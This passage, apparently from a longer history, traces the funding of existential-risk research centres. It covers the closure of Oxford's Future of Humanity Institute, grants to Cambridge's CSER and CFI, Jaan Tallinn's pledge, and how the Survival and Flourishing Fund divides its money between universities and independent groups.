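Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. According to Sandberg, the donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. At FHI's 2014 rate of £77,000 a year for a researcher with proper support, £13.3 million would have paid for more than 170 years of one researcher's work. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, three times as many as at the end of 2013, and had put desks in every space it could find.

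FHI could choose its own research with this money, which Sandberg calls unrestricted, but Open Philanthropy had made a large part of the second grant depend on successful hiring. FHI could not hire anyone without the faculty, which had few administrators to handle new appointments. Starting in 2020, the faculty froze hiring and fundraising at the institute.

The hiring freeze gradually shrank FHI, because most of its researchers had fixed-term contracts and it could not replace anyone whose contract ended or who found a better job. It lost several lead researchers and many of its junior ones. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

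Smaller matters were difficult too. An FHI administrator invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It had taken that many to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the Future of Humanity Institute's remaining staff. Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a four-paragraph statement replaced the institute's website on the day it closed. In the statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty.

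The university said even less. In a short statement to the philosophy blog Daily Nous, Oxford called the closure a "difficult decision", thanked the research team for its contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. It gave no reason for the closure. A reader who copied the statement into an online discussion, *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, called it a "non-statement", which seems fair.

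Nearly all the detail therefore comes from FHI's side. Sandberg warns that his history is biased and incomplete. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, picked out a passage in which he admits that FHI had not put enough effort into university politics.

The faculty may have had a reasonable complaint. In 2014 FHI could usually avoid full overheads on posts that philanthropists paid for. If that was still true in 2018, the philosophy faculty had to manage contracts and payroll for dozens of extra people with little extra money. That could explain a pause in hiring, but it is a weaker explanation for why the faculty also stopped FHI from raising money, some of which might have paid for administrators.

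FHI did not close for lack of donors. It had a large grant it could not fully use, and the faculty would have had little reason to ban fundraising if nobody had wanted to give. Donors also supported the Centre for the Governance of AI, the team that left FHI. In the second half of 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises much of Tallinn's giving, recommended $591,000 for the centre.

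Oxford as a whole did not turn against the subject either. In 2025 the same fund recommended $311,000 of Tallinn's money for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, payable to the university's development trust. James Martin's school was thus still taking money for work on AI a year after the closure of FHI, which he had helped to start. Bostrom now works outside the university, at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. The fund recommended $170,000 for it in 2024 and $60,000 in 2025, small sums compared with what he had at FHI.

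### A director for CSER

The grants CSER had put together in 2019 were due to end by the middle of 2024, and CSER also needed a new director.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists $1 million for CSER in *University of Cambridge*, a grant notice dated 5 July 2023. According to the notice, FLI's support over the previous year had let the centre fund a director for a full five years. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, was to start that month. The notice adds that without FLI, CSER could not have recruited a director, let alone one of his calibre.

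It is not entirely clear how the $1 million relates to the director's salary. The phrase "over the last year" in the notice suggests that FLI may have paid or promised some of the money earlier, and the notice also mentions the research that the director's work would support. If the whole sum was for the five years, it came to $200,000 a year, or a little under £160,000 at the exchange rate of the time, which should be more than enough for a professor's salary and pension.

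Connelly's five years of funding, a long term by CSER's standards, should last until the summer of 2028. This meant he could plan research and look for money without also having to raise his own salary.

The arrangement would interest anyone who worries about donors' influence. Tallinn helped to found both FLI and CSER, and FLI, which concentrates heavily on AI, was now paying for the most senior job at a centre that studies many other risks. But the notice doesn't read like the work of a funder trying to narrow CSER's interests. Of the 24 publications CSER produced in 2022, it singles out one on catastrophic climate change and one on preparing for huge volcanic eruptions. It mentions AI only in a list of subjects on which CSER had advised governments, alongside pandemics and the nuclear risks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. FLI probably knew what sort of centre it was supporting. (CSER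 may well have supplied the wording, so it is better evidence of what FLI was content to publish than of what FLI most wanted.)

### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

Also in 2023, Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which put CSER and CFI under one roof with a third group, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. CSER describes the institute's purpose as research and teaching on how technology changes societies and what to do about it.

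The change matters because a research centre that depends on grants can close when they end. Centres within one institute can share administrators, and the institute can run degrees and ask the university for lecturers, as an ordinary department does. The first students began CSER's master's degree in October 2025, thirteen years after Price, Rees and Tallinn announced the centre.

Unlike a grant, tuition fees arrive every year for as long as students enrol, without a new research proposal. They also come from many people, none of whom can threaten to withdraw a large share of the budget.

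Suppose, for illustration, that twenty students enrol each year and the centre keeps £10,000 of each fee after the university's share. That makes £200,000 a year, about 1.5 times what CSER was getting from the Isaac Newton Trust. Some of that money has to pay for teaching, and if only ten students enrol the following year, the income halves while the cost of teaching hardly falls. A researcher who spends two days a week teaching also has only three left for research, so a degree may keep a centre open without leading to many more papers.

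A permanent post, such as a lectureship, brings a centre no income but removes a cost, because the university pays the salary for the rest of that person's career, whether or not donors remain interested. This commitment is also why universities create so few permanent posts.

CSER appears to have had at least one permanent post. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, an undated staff list from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, includes Charlotte Hammer as assistant professor in global risk and resilience. Assistant professorships at Cambridge are usually permanent once the holder has passed probation. Eight of the other seventeen people were research associates or senior research associates, the usual titles for researchers on grants. The list omits Connelly, so it may be out of date, but the proportions suggest that CSER still relied mostly on temporary money.

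The University of Cambridge has also kept asking the public for donations through a fundraising page, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, where visitors can give by card or set up a direct debit. Small regular gifts could be useful to a centre with fixed-term staff because they tend not to be tied to a project, but it would take a great many of them to replace a grant from FLI.

### CFI reaches ten years

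CFI did not have to worry about this for most of the decade. It opened in October 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust for ten years. The grant ran out in October 2026 if the ten years began at the opening, or would last until spring 2027 if they began with the research posts, which were due to start in April 2017. Either way, the centre has reached the point that Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh had to plan for in 2015.

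As part of the new institute, CFI has a place in the university that does not depend on the Trust, but this does not guarantee its researchers' pay. Those on other funders' grants can continue until the grants end, and those in university posts can stay, but anyone funded by the Trust needs a new source of salary.

Part of CFI's work on AI safety already has another funder. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $280,000 of Tallinn's money for AI: Futures and Responsibility, the programme that CFI shares with CSER. The money was for general support, so the programme could decide how to use it. The sum is about a fifth of what CFI could spend in an average year under the Leverhulme grant, and it has to cover work at both centres.

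CFI cannot count on a second grant because, under its later rules, the Trust will not normally fund a centre again. The next competition would also come too late to prevent a gap in funding. According to the University of Glasgow, the Trust's centenary round opens in February 2027, with outlines due in June. If the Trust takes as long as it did in the previous round, it will choose the winners in about March 2028, roughly seventeen months after CFI's tenth anniversary.

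Cambridge could still bid for a different centre, perhaps with some of the same people. The Trust does not plan to limit the subjects, so AI would be eligible. If Cambridge can again lead only one bid, the university would first have to choose this one over any other internal proposals.

Glasgow expects partner universities in a bid to contribute staff time or facilities. That could make it harder to bring four universities together, as CFI did, and the Oxford institute that joined the original bid no longer exists.

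### Tallinn's pledge

Tallinn's giving has grown far beyond his support for CSER. In 2020, *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* publicly committed him to five years of giving, with the amount tied to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. For 2024 he had to give at least 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, which was $2,100, so his minimum was $42 million.

Basing the pledge on the currency's lowest price protected Tallinn if the currency crashed, but he gave more than he had to. Tallinn (2025) reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that his donations paid for $51 million of grants in 2024, plus $2 million for administration and software. The pledge ended that year, but he said he would go on giving, and he had already made more than $4 million of grants in the first three months of 2025.

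His seed gift to CSER was £60,000, or about $100,000 at the rate Beckstead used in 2014. The grants he paid for in 2024 totaled about 500 times that amount.

### How the fund divides the money

Much of this goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which had received the money from Tallinn. It calls itself a "virtual fund" because it mainly organises applications and advises donors. Its account is at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which had also paid out Musk's grants in 2015.

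The fund's method tries to solve a common problem for rich donors. Tallinn cannot examine a hundred applications himself, but he doesn't want to hand all the decisions to one adviser either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains how he shares the work with a group of evaluators. (The S stands for "simulation".)

Each evaluator estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at every applicant, and how quickly that value would fall as the applicant received more. In a simple case, an evaluator might score one group at 10 points per dollar for its first $100,000 and 4 points per dollar for the next $100,000, and a second group at 6 points per dollar for its first $100,000. With $200,000 to spend, the evaluator would do best to give each group $100,000, even though the first group is the favourite.

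Tallinn then estimates, in the same way, how valuable it would be to let each evaluator direct more of his money. Software combines these numbers and simulates many ways of dividing the budget. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their estimates during the round, and Tallinn can adjust the results at the end.

The method favours applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if the others are not. In 2025 the evaluators recommended about $1.6 million for MIRI, and all but $46,000 of it came from the three paying special attention to freedom. The six in the main group recommended almost nothing. An ordinary panel that averaged everyone's scores would probably have given MIRI much less. In 2013 CSER might have had a better chance with a fund like this than with the European Research Council.

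Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the six, was helping to divide $34.3 million in 2025. In 2014 he had been looking for another £20,000 a year so that CSER could hire its first postdoc.

Tallinn still has a great deal of control. He decides how much to trust each evaluator, publishes his priorities and can make grants that the process did not recommend. The evaluators sometimes support work outside his priorities. The grants therefore depend a good deal on who the evaluators are, and three of the twelve in 2025 chose to remain anonymous.

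The fund also introduced matching pledges that year because, Tallinn said, its money was "getting ridiculously contested". Applicants could choose to make part of their award conditional on raising money elsewhere, and the software improved their scores if they chose this option. They also chose how much the fund would pay for each outside dollar, from 25 cents to $4. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose the lowest rate, so it had to raise about $2.8 million to collect its full pledge of $696,000. Pledges made up $9.7 million of the round. James Martin had used a similar idea at Oxford in 2009, with much larger donors.

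### Who gets it now

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* records $2 million for the fund's first round, at the end of 2019. The main round of 2026 came to $63.6 million, more than twice the fund's highest estimate. The individual grants in that round add up to about $34 million from Tallinn, including some $9 million in matching pledges, and $29 million from Dustin Moskovitz, co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

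Very little of the money goes directly to universities:

| Main round | Expected total | Paid directly to universities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $19.9 million | $1.68 million | 8.5% |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | $0.58 million | 1.7% |
| 2026 | $63.6 million | $1.05 million | 1.7% |

Cornell was the largest university recipient in 2026, with $460,000. Oxford and Cambridge received nothing directly. Cambridge's only grant in the fund's rounds since the start of 2022 was $280,000 for AI: Futures and Responsibility in 2024. That was about half of one per cent of what Tallinn gave that year, and nearly three times his seed gift.

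These figures understate what reaches academics, because some groups with university ties receive their money through an outside charity. In 2023 the fund recommended $380,000 for the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory and named the university as the recipient. In 2026 it recommended $329,000 for the same laboratory, payable to BERI. In that round it also recommended $1.6 million for the Oxford China Policy Lab through BERI. Counting these two grants and a smaller project with a Berkeley research centre as university work would raise the 2026 share to just under 5 per cent.

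The main rounds also exclude grants the fund makes without waiting for applications. In 2024 these included $400,000 for an economist at Stanford and $4 million for Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal with close university ties. Mila can spend part of its grant on overheads, according to the grant notice. Counting these two grants would noticeably increase the share of the 2024 money that went to universities and their close partners.

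Even so, most of it goes to independent organisations, many of which do things that would be awkward for a university. In 2026 Tallinn's money included just over $1 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, and $807,000 for a centre that supports journalism about AI. It also included up to $2.2 million for METR, which tests what advanced AI systems can do. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another's security before they release new models.

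The fund lists only successful applicants, so universities may have applied less often or done worse when they did. Tallinn's evaluators had good reasons to prefer independent groups, because these set their own rules on hiring and overheads. After what happened to FHI, a donor might also wonder whether a university would let an institute spend the money.
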